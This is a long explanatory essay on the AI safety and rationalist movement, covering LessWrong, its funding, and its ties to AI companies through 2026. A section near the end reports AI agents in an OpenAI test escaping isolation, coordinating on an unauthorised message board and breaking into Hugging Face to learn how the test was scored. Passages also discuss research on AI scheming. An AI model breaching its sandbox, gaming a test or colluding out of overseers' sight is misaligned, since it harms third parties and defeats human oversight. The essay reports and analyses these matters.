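In November 2021 MIRI published a set of online discussions in which Yudkowsky called humanity's position "incredibly grim". He saw no way out through hard work alone, and thought the best preparation for an unforeseen stroke of luck was "trying to die with more dignity". The transcripts were so long that Scott Alexander, one of the community's most popular writers, wrote a summary of one of them.

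In the title of a LessWrong post on 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced "Death With Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He predicted that if researchers at an AI company found signs that their system might be planning to deceive them, managers would carry on because the signs would be uncertain and competitors would be close behind.

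He defined "dignity" as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit of dignity. Raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% earns about one bit, and so does raising it from 50% to 67%, although the first change would save one world in a thousand and the second would save one in six. The scale doesn't change which of two plans with known effects is better, because anything that raises the probability of survival also raises the log odds. It is mainly a way to motivate people, since it gives someone in a nearly hopeless situation something to achieve.

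Much of the post is about conduct. Yudkowsky warned that desperate people tend to assume their favourite scheme will work, because otherwise everyone dies. Someone who keeps making such assumptions, he wrote, soon ends up planning for a world far from the real one, and the resulting schemes usually do harm. He also rejected lying to keep people calm or to raise money, since nobody can coordinate with people they can't trust. When an imaginary questioner asked about self-proclaimed fans who don't seem safe to be around, he answered, "I failed to teach them whatever it is I know."

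At the end, the questioner asks whether this is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!", which allows anyone who found the message unbearable to take it as a joke. He then tells the reader to choose which world to live in by working out what is true.

The post became one of the site's highest-scoring of the year and drew more than 500 comments. One of the most prominent comments rejected the slogan with an obscenity and argued that, whatever the odds, it was emotionally the same as giving up. Another commenter said the votes made them feel they were "going crazy" and asked people to explain their votes. Someone replied that the post had helped convince them that nobody knew what to do and that they should therefore work on alignment themselves. Another reader said the post had brought them to tears and asked for guidance on mental health. A vote could reflect several kinds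 of approval. In June 2022 LessWrong added a separate agreement vote for comments, so that users could reward a good argument for a conclusion they rejected.

A critic on LessWrong complained that Yudkowsky had been announcing extreme odds without explaining what had changed his mind. Some people pursuing other approaches to alignment felt "hung out to dry". A MIRI colleague replied, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's endorsement, that only the title and the final answer were jokes and that MIRI had not given up. The colleague also opposed any norm of holding pessimistic claims to a higher standard than optimistic ones, since both are claims of fact. The critic denied wanting such a norm and said the problem was the missing explanation.

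The colleague could also show that Yudkowsky did not speak for everyone. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, from a survey of AI safety researchers a year earlier, gives median answers of 20% and 30% to two questions about the chance of AI badly damaging humanity's future. On the second question, the five MIRI researchers who responded gave 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers can't establish much, but all were far above the overall median of 30%.

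Within about a week, the LessWrong user landfish proposed a rival slogan in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card that could still save a losing player. A good player who is far behind identifies what would have to happen to win and prepares for it, however unlikely. Landfish thought playing to your outs was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a healthier attitude, since an internet search for "dying with dignity" mostly brings up results about terminally ill patients ending their own lives. He had also spoken to a leading alignment researcher who was less motivated because of Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure.

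Commenters pointed out that a card player knows what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways AI might turn out well, so people who think they have found the only out might do something drastic and ruin chances they hadn't noticed. One commenter expected the post to do most readers good but worried that a few bad reactions could outweigh this, because causing huge damage is much easier than solving the problem. Landfish called this a legitimate concern but took some comfort that people drawn to rash plans tend to carry them out badly, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

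Much of this argument was about attitude. Landfish assumed that humanity was very likely doomed, and another commenter, though less sure than Yudkowsky, was willing to start from the idea that the odds of doom might well be high. A belief can become common on a forum this way, as people who dispute a slogan get used to reasoning from its premise. About 30 later posts and comments, on subjects including mental health and animal welfare, link to landfish's reply. The latest is from August 2026.

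Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction spread much less widely. In a February 2026 survey on existential risk, the median estimate among the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers was a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. This survey and the earlier one had different questions and respondents, so comparing them can't show a trend, but both medians are far from Yudkowsky's position.

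MIRI didn't give up either. In the 2022 post, Yudkowsky had denied that AI risk was mainly a problem of getting people to listen. Even if Google's DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he wrote, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world a year or so later. Two years later, MIRI (2024) announced that broad public communication and policy change were now its top priority. It had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

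### Who answers the surveys

Most of what is known about LessWrong's users comes from surveys they run themselves. The organiser of the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* called the demographic questions "our best view into who's using the site" and used the answers to work out how to help local meetups.

The 2023 survey had 558 responses. About 75% of respondents were cisgender men and 10% were women, and the rest described themselves as transgender or non-binary. The median age was 29. Almost half lived in the United States, and 79% were non-Hispanic white. Most had a degree, and most worked in computing, engineering or another technical field. Two-thirds were atheists. The most common political labels were liberal (32%), libertarian (25%) and social democratic (22%), which suggests that the movement doesn't have a single ideology.

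These figures describe the people who chose to answer. Screwtape (2024), in *2023 Survey Results*, reports 166 responses in 2009, 3,083 in 2016 and 61 in 2020. The readership can hardly have shrunk fiftyfold in four years, so the totals must depend heavily on how organisers ran and advertised each survey. In 2023 Screwtape tested this by advertising the survey in one place at a time and counting the responses over the next day or two. Casual readers and people who have left are presumably the least likely to fill in a long questionnaire. The surveys also don't measure the wider group of people who fear AI, many of whom have never used LessWrong.

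LessWrong's user surveys are useful for checking claims about what is typical of the site. In 2016, 664 of 3,060 respondents, or about 22%, identified as effective altruists, so the overlap between the two movements was large but far from complete. LessWrong also has a reputation for neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement that attracted some of its early users and that Yudkowsky has strongly rejected. Only 28 people in the same survey, under 1%, called themselves neoreactionary. Some may have preferred not to admit it, but a great many would have had to hide it for the view to be common.

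### Berkeley, offline

Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit that runs LessWrong, also runs Lighthaven, an events campus in a former Berkeley hotel that it began acquiring in late 2022. Lighthaven hosts LessOnline, an annual gathering of bloggers and other people associated with the site. In *Notes from LessOnline 2025* (2025), a first-time visitor who had just received a Harvard PhD compares the atmosphere to that of the MIT campus and jokes about being ready to stop worrying about cuts to science funding and start worrying about existential risk.

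Many safety researchers also work close together. The Guardian's *The office block where AI ‘doomers’ gather to predict the apocalypse* describes a tower in central Berkeley where they examine advanced AI models for signs of danger. One expert there expressed sympathy with the idea that San Francisco could be the new Wuhan, where the first known Covid-19 outbreak occurred. In *Among the AI Doomsayers*, Andrew Marantz (2024) wrote about the people behind such warnings for The New Yorker.

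Private life reinforces these ties. Transformer reports that some researchers in rationalist and effective altruist circles live with, date and socialise online with only one another, and that it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without friends or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. These relationships help people share information and find colleagues. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said choosing someone he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger from the internet.

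It also makes evidence harder to count. Someone may hear the same argument from a housemate, a colleague and a speaker at Lighthaven, and feel that three people have confirmed it. If all three learned it from the same post, the second and third hearings add almost no evidence under Bayes' theorem. LessWrong users know this well, but it is hard to apply in a social circle where nobody keeps track of who learned what from whom.

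The writer Jasmine Sun studies the neighbouring world of the AI companies by going to parties and conferences and holding hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading companies. In June 2026 she described her findings to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism. When she asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, most had none. She also said it was "not an uncommon belief" among them that AI had something like a 10% chance of killing everybody. Some kept building it because they hoped for an end to disease and scarcity, others because they thought a competitor would build it if they didn't.

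She divides Silicon Valley into "little tribes", among them effective altruists, accelerationists and the progress studies movement, which looks for ways to speed up technological and economic progress. Being called a doomer lowers a person's status more among startup founders and investors than at the AI companies, where quite a few people have such fears. Some influential people she met expect superhuman AI and don't mind if humans lose control to it. One told her at a conference that he was more worried about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge. She considers such views rare. Her evidence is hard to check, because her sources are anonymous and she chose them herself, sometimes from her friends.

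### Religion and counterculture

The religious studies scholar Robert Geraci argued in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) that popular books on robotics and AI follow the pattern of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a flawed present gives way, after a radical break, to a new world where people have better bodies. He wrote mainly about enthusiasts such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but the pattern also fits people who expect either paradise or extinction. The anthropologist Beth Singler has analysed LessWrong thought experiments as "implicit religion", a term for secular commitments that take a religious form. The term can apply even though many respondents to LessWrong's surveys are atheists, because it describes the form of a commitment.

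The comparison with apocalyptic movements helps explain how outsiders reacted, but it is less useful for judging the belief itself. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that academics used to regard people worried about existential risk with the suspicion they would have for someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Warnings about nuclear war also describe a sudden end to the world, and they are reasonable because the missiles exist. Unlike members of most apocalyptic movements, people on LessWrong publish probabilities and revise them, and their belief gives them no better chance of survival than anyone else. In his 2022 post, Yudkowsky offers them only the satisfaction of having seen the truth and tried.

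Other observers trace the movement to counterculture and science fiction. Lawfare's review of a book by the science writer Adam Becker attributes the movement's ideas to a mixture of analytic philosophy and science fiction, and describes a loose community of longtermists, rationalists and believers in the Singularity who argue endlessly online and in person. Becker thinks their confidence in technology leads them to wish away physical limits and difficult political problems. Some critics group these movements with several others under the acronym TESCREAL. Yudkowsky gave a similar account of his roots in 2022, when he called himself close to a typical libertarian-leaning science-fiction fan, from a culture that grew up on books in which the villains are people who abandon their ethics at the first sign of trouble.

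The word "counterculture" fits the movement's early years better than the present. For about a decade, the movement had little support from universities and built its own forum, conferences and shared homes. It still opposes the startup world's belief that faster technological progress is always better, but many of its members now work at some of the richest companies in the world.

### Roko's basilisk

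On 23 July 2010 a user called Roko Mijic posted what became LessWrong's best-known thought experiment, Roko's basilisk, named after a mythical creature that kills with a look. It builds on Yudkowsky's work on decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory, two players do better if both cooperate than if both betray each other, but each is tempted to betray the other. Roko started from the idea that two players can cooperate without any contact if both use Yudkowsky's theory and know that they do. He extended this to cooperation between people today and a future superintelligence. In his argument, a well-meaning superintelligence would want people to build it sooner so that it could do more good. If people today can predict that it will punish anyone who knew about it and didn't help, the threat can influence them before the AI exists. Anyone who reads the argument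 therefore becomes a possible target.

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the subject for five years. He didn't think the argument worked, because the AI would gain nothing by punishing people once it existed, and the threat could work only if people knew far more about the future AI than they do. But Roko had reported that the idea was giving someone nightmares, and Yudkowsky feared that a better version might exist. The ban made the argument famous. In 2014 Slate called it "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", and in 2018 a shared joke about it helped bring Musk and the singer Grimes together.

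Gwern, a prominent LessWrong user, said that only a few people on the site seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. In 2015, Rob Bensinger of MIRI described Roko's post as an argument against building such an AI. The episode is therefore poor evidence of what rationalists believe, but it shows a good deal about how far they will follow a strange argument, since on most forums nobody would have thought the post could hurt anyone.

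### The Zizians and the charge of cult

At least one reader took such ideas seriously. Ziz LaSota, who used to read and comment on LessWrong, wrote on her blog that she had come to expect hostile AIs to torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. A small group formed around her. Outsiders call it the Zizians, and news reports have since linked it to a series of killings.

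Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a rationalist non-profit in Berkeley, thinks the community's own beliefs are part of the explanation. She says people think AI will either bring utopia or "literally kill everybody", which she calls "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics". Yudkowsky made a related argument in his 2022 post, although it doesn't mention LaSota. He wrote that some people who try to judge actions only by their consequences notice the direct benefits of robbing a bank for charity but not the damage to trust, the risk of getting caught or what would happen if everyone did it. He advised them to give up this kind of reasoning and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

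There are good reasons to think the Zizians were not typical. Thousands of people have answered LessWrong's surveys, while the Zizians were a tiny group, and the site and its affiliated meetups eventually banned them for behaviour they described as aggressive. LaSota's belief that AIs would punish her for trying to save the world is also very different from the usual argument for worrying about AI. Still, the group came out of the rationalist community and used its ideas. A movement that tells people the whole future is at stake should expect a few to conclude that ordinary rules no longer apply, and a few can be enough to do harm, as the commenter on landfish's post feared.

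Critics also use "cult" as a political charge against the wider community. A cult ordinarily has a leader whom members cannot openly contradict, and it is hard to leave. The first part does not describe LessWrong, because users attacked the founder's best-known post of 2022 in its comments, and other users upvoted the attacks. The 2010 ban did restrict what people could discuss, but it was unusual enough to become famous. The second part is harder to dismiss. Members are free to leave, but someone whose job, home and partner all come from the same circle may lose a lot by leaving, even though no leader imposes that loss.

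### The complaint about insularity

Many people in the field have a more ordinary worry, that its members talk mostly to each other. In 2024 FAR AI, a non-profit that does safety research, published interviews with 17 experts on AI risk, and insularity was among the mistakes they identified. Transformer published a more detailed version of the same complaint in 2025. The outlet is hardly hostile to the field, since its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy.

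The circle became closed for understandable reasons. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe", so the people who worked on it mainly had each other to discuss it with. Researchers can also get detailed comments much sooner on LessWrong than through academic conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI.

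Krueger, a sharp critic of the result, reported in 2023 the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at mainstream machine-learning venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and didn't want to. He also warned that some claims on LessWrong, such as the assumption that AIs will be rational agents, led established researchers to place its users at the peak of "mount stupid", the stage at which people know little but feel most certain.

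The habit also harms the research. Specialists in language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, ignore academic work and reinvent existing methods. Another team compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes, and argued that research on scheming could repeat the ape researchers' errors. The team sees a constant risk of groupthink because most papers that claim to have found scheming come from a small, overlapping group of researchers who already expected powerful AI soon. It wants stricter evidence because it takes the danger of scheming seriously.

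Sending everything to academic journals and conferences would not solve the problem. Machine-learning reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and so many have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that a major conference has condemned the practice. The separation is also shrinking. Saphra says safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students in university computer science departments.

Sun thinks insularity affects public messaging as well as research. In interview extracts published by her host, Zershaaneh Qureshi, she says that many AI researchers in San Francisco look forward to a universal basic income and endless leisure, and that Silicon Valley's utopia includes living forever. Most Americans want to work, she says, and many don't want to live forever. She thinks people in "very insular communities" don't realise how little their utopia appeals to everyone else, so even their hopeful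 messages fail to win people over.

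## How recruitment and money carried the ideas into AI companies

The circles around LessWrong may talk mostly to each other, but their ideas, and many of their people, reached the companies that build advanced AI. In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the social effects of technology, and four colleagues at CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy, began studying how this happened. *First Monday* published their study in 2024 in an openly critical special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors think the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can publish.

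Ahmed and her colleagues describe the AI safety community as an epistemic community, a network of people who share values and methods for producing knowledge. They argue that effective altruists, longtermists and students of existential risk now form one such community because their recruits write research that attracts more recruits. They don't try to settle whether the community is right about the danger.

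In a 2024 interview on the podcast Overthink, *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed explained how she and her colleagues identified the people who do AI safety work. They started with the FTX Future Fund, the grant-making body of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and then examined the websites, books and institutions that people in the field shared. A sample that starts with one donor's grants will probably look more unified than the field is.

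### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

The study covers four kinds of activity: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

The career advice comes largely from 80,000 Hours, which compares problems by their importance, their tractability (how much extra work would help) and their neglectedness (how few people already work on them). AI safety used to score extremely well because everyone's lives could be at stake and hardly anyone worked on it. Ahmed points out that the argument weakens as it draws more people to the field, which now has plenty of money and attention. The 80,000 Hours job board has listed posts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the British government, so a reader who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe could end up at a company building the systems they feared.

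Forecasts of superhuman AI within three to five years make the work feel urgent. Someone who believes them has good reason to change jobs now and little reason to wait for peer review. In 2024 Ahmed wondered what people who expected it that soon would say when the time ran out. The earliest of those deadlines, 2027, has not yet passed.

Much of the research appears first on the forums, without peer review, and other researchers quickly build on it. Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) examined ten published alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in substance. Only one person coded the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. The lack of checks concerns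 Navaie because alignment researchers have to show that a disaster will not happen, which takes much stronger evidence than showing that a system usually works.

Prize competitions bring in outsiders quickly. In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its forecasts. One forecast was a 15% chance that, if people developed AGI by 2070, they would lose control of it with catastrophic and permanent results. Sceptics could enter, and the largest prizes were for the largest changes in either direction. But entrants had to start from the fund's numbers and framing. FTX collapsed before the fund could award the prizes.

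### From student group to laboratory

Ahmed and her colleagues open their study with an imaginary computer science student at an American university. The student is curious about the ethics of AI, joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums, where discussions about doing the most good persuade the student to work on AI risk. The student joins a technology company to build language models, and reads forum papers on safety in the evenings. Eventually the student realises that the same community is also influencing what companies, journalists and officials think about AI. The researchers say that real people follow a very similar path.

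Ahmed found that newcomers came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and that they shared a small canon. Besides *Superintelligence*, it included *What We Owe the Future* by William MacAskill and *The Precipice* by Toby Ord, both Oxford philosophers who helped to found effective altruism. Training programmes follow the reading groups. MATS, one of the best known, pairs candidates with experienced researchers in what Campos and Schiff describe as a six-month programme.

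By one unpublished estimate, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, although many of the programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. People who want to influence policy can take a similar route through fellowships in Washington.

Recruits who end up at AI companies can earn a lot, and Ahmed mentions a salary of perhaps $400,000 for alignment work at Anthropic. But money doesn't fully explain why people join, and some give it up, like the man at the San Francisco picnic who had turned down Amazon for a fellowship. Ahmed found most of the people she interviewed very earnest. Some wore effective altruism merchandise while insisting that they weren't effective altruists and just liked the community. She thinks people are drawn in large part by having a place to discuss these fears without stigma.

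Recruiters can argue that bringing in others like themselves multiplies their own impact. *Now What*, a LessWrong post on building up the field, jokingly calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument". The arithmetic is correct for any one recruiter, but if everyone followed it, nobody would do the research. Some organisers also worry about what the recruits learn. By late 2022 one was warning that participants might come to believe that AI risk matters without fully understanding why, or without having dealt with strong counterarguments. Such participants would be relying mainly on trust in other people's judgement.

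### Who pays

Most of the private money comes from one couple, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. They have given away more than $5 billion to all causes, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. Their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff, so they work closely with Open Philanthropy, which they helped to found and which became Coefficient Giving in 2025. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's AI risk grants at $330 million by 2023. The money supported almost every stage of the imaginary student's career, paying for courses, fellowships, conferences, independent researchers and institutes, including MIRI and Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

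For most of 2022 the field had another donor of comparable ambition. Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, backed the Future Fund, which opened in February with plans to give away at least $100 million that year. In November his exchange went bankrupt, the fund's staff resigned and the grants stopped. A jury convicted him of fraud the following year. Campos and Schiff cite the scandal as a warning to any movement that depends on a few wealthy donors, because the movement takes on its donors' risks.

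The collapse made the field even more dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Coefficient Giving gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. The post argues that the problem is how much grantees rely on each funder, rather than the number of funders. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a comparison of grant-makers, also ranks Coefficient Giving as by far the biggest. Smaller funders on its list, such as Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund, handle a few million dollars a year.

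This dependence can make people cautious. Two researchers who published a critique of the methods of existential-risk studies said it was the most emotionally draining paper they had ever written, and that they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. One argument during the process was about whether funders in the movement would stop supporting them and their institutions. Their account doesn't show that any funder punished them, but people can censor themselves without being threatened if they believe a donor could end their funding with a single decision.

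Funding also affects which strategies get support. Some people in the movement say that research charities have plenty of money while lobbying groups are short of it, and they urge individual donors to make up the shortfall. Ahmed says that those who want to stop AI development altogether are "not particularly well funded". This may be partly because American tax law restricts lobbying by charities. The people who most resemble the popular idea of a doomer have received less money than researchers whose work is useful to AI companies.

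Coefficient Giving has tried to bring in more donors. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that, across all causes, total giving rose by more than 50% that year and money from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled, to over $200 million. More donors make the organisation less dependent on one fortune, but its own staff still advise on where the money goes. The forum post therefore argues for two separate organisations rather than one larger one.

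*A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, claims that public money overtook philanthropy as a source of AI safety funding around 2023, as Britain, Canada, Australia, the European Union and others funded institutes and research. It also counts about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups. The growth in public money is consistent with the complaint about Coefficient Giving, because a government that funds its own institute gives little help to an independent researcher who needs a grant.

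### How many people

In 2025, an analyst estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time staff, roughly 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 the same analyst had counted about 400, only 100 of them outside technical research. The faster growth in non-technical work fits Campos and Schiff's account of a movement that turned towards policy after ChatGPT.

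The estimate is rough. The analyst found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then guessed how many people at each worked on safety. Several readers objected. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said his centre had about 18 people, not the 10 listed. Another, from a Cambridge centre with a listed staff of 25, thought only about a quarter of them belonged in the count. The list also left out many academics and Chinese groups. The number is best read as a count of people at organisations known for safety work, and the whole field is probably larger.

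Even so, the field is tiny beside the industry its members hope to restrain. The list puts the combined safety staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta at about 110. Working from her own rough estimate, the columnist Parmy Olson writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight. If the estimate of fellowship graduates is right, the programmes will turn out about twice as many people in 2026 as the whole field employed in 2025. Many of them will need jobs elsewhere, and the AI companies are hiring.

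### How the fear helped to start the race

People who feared AI also helped found AI companies. Around 2010 Yudkowsky introduced Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, to the investor Peter Thiel, then the main donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which Campos and Schiff call the first AI company with the stated mission of developing AGI. Legg already shared the fear of AI, and in a 2011 interview on LessWrong he named it as his number one risk for the century.

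*Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind. Musk recommended the book on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early in 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, recommended it on his blog. That May he emailed Musk that he thought humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, someone other than Google should do it first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued Altman.

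OpenAI opened that December as a non-profit, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk, Altman, Thiel and others. Its aim was to build AGI, which it later defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and to ensure that everyone benefited. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the "doomer" canon inspired Altman to found the company. His writing at the time supports this, although he also had the ordinary ambitions of a start-up investor. In February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by getting many people interested in it and helping DeepMind raise money. He added that Yudkowsky had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed teasing a critic, but the introduction to Thiel supports his claim about DeepMind's funding.

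The founders believe that somebody will build AGI whatever cautious people do, so refusing to take part changes only who builds it first. They reason that a cautious company at the frontier can study the most capable models, attract researchers who care about safety, and set an example for its competitors. This works only if AI improves gradually enough for people to learn from their mistakes. Yudkowsky expects the first serious failure to be final, so on his assumptions the plan makes little sense.

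Campos and Schiff write that power shifted in 2015 and 2016 towards people who found the gradual picture more plausible. They name Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked on safety at OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, equal to about a tenth of everything it had granted for AI risk by 2023, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board. The foundation's announcement disclosed that Amodei and Christiano advised it, that both shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Scott Alexander compared this situation to environmental activists and oil executives being close friends.

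People in the movement still argue about that grant. Critics say it helped OpenAI succeed and so brought dangerous AI closer. Defenders say that without it, OpenAI would have raised funds slightly earlier or from someone else, so the grant had little effect on the pace of AI and may have bought some influence over its safety. Effective altruists routinely judge charities by comparing results with what would have happened otherwise, but nobody can observe what would have happened without this grant.

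### Anthropic and the charge that the plan failed

OpenAI had promised to share its technology openly, but it drew back, partly out of fear of what malicious people might do with it. In 2018 it published a charter that committed it to stop competing and start helping if a careful rival came close to building AGI first. The next year it created a for-profit arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. Around the end of 2020 the Amodeis and several colleagues left over disagreements about the company's direction, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic.

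Anthropic's founders had lost confidence in OpenAI but still accepted the argument for creating it. Anthropic publicly justifies its existence by arguing that powerful AI is probably coming regardless, so it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier. Safety donors helped fund the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a longtime funder of existential-risk work, led its first investment round, and FTX invested about $500 million in 2022.

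Critics inside the movement say this repeated the mistake. DeepMind had once been alone, but now three well-funded companies each had a reason to fear being second. Some safety research also helped products reach the market. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which behaviour they preferred, a technique they hoped would help with alignment. OpenAI later used a version of it to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, whose success set off a rush of investment. Campos and Schiff report that some people mainly blame OpenAI and Anthropic for speeding up AI, while others think the two companies are far more concerned about risk than rivals such as Meta. Lightcone, the non-profit behind LessWrong, closed one of its core programmes because its leaders could no longer tell whether it was doing good or harm.

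The charge is hard to prove. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern chatbots, in 2017, and large companies had strong commercial reasons to build on it. Without OpenAI, someone else would probably have released a similar chatbot, perhaps a year or several years later. Whether that delay would have mattered depends on how much safety researchers could have done in the extra time without capable models to study.

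The promise that cautious insiders could restrain a company has a worse record. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used the formal power that was supposed to matter most in an emergency and dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. One of the directors, Helen Toner, had worked at Open Philanthropy. The company's main investor opposed the board, and almost all the staff, whose shares depended on the company's success, threatened to leave. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him, including Toner, lost their seats. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent systems, resigned, said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and moved to Anthropic.

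Similar quarrels continue on a smaller scale. When three people left the same safety organisation to launch a start-up together, the Effective Altruism Forum user casebash angrily called it "a massive burning of the commons" in *casebash's Shortform*. The comment seems to refer to Mechanize, which former staff of the forecasting group Epoch AI founded in 2025 to help automate work across the economy. If organisations that measure AI progress come to expect such departures, they may start choosing staff for loyalty, which would make their forecasts less trustworthy.

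### 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were the likely source. OpenAI describes the incident in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

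METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, not to steal the answers. This fits the worry that training produces systems that pursue a score in ways their makers never intended. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument for catastrophe, since an attack aimed at understanding a test is very different from an attempt to gain lasting control. METR grew out of the research centre that Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI. The same small community supplied some of OpenAI's early leaders and, about ten years later, one of its outside investigators.

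OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

Within days Coxon resigned from Anthropic. His warning covered the whole industry, including Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI to do things more carefully. NDTV (2026) reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, which makes it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, though it doesn't make his forecast any more accurate. Whether companies profit from such warnings is a separate question. Employees also wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier".

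Amodei used nearly the same words for his essay of 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, was starting to happen across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic could commit to the evaluators by itself, and did. The rest depended on competitors, and Anthropic was originally founded as a careful company because its founders expected competitors to refuse.

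The initial response was better than that reasoning would predict. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, and Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Neither man had agreed to a specific limit on training. On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, noting that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

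## How the warnings reached the public

Amodei's call to pace the frontier made headlines in September 2026 partly because many readers already knew roughly what he feared. Few would have known in 2022. Until then, people in AI safety wrote mostly for one another and for the officials and executives they could meet in private. According to Transformer, they worried that publicity might start the race to superintelligence they hoped to prevent. The worry was reasonable, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had become a bestseller and helped inspire OpenAI. After ChatGPT, the race was under way anyway, and they had much less reason to keep quiet.

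### Two letters and a magazine article

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not act quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

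The signatories supported their case by quoting OpenAI, which had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of the computing power used for new models. The signatories said that point had arrived.

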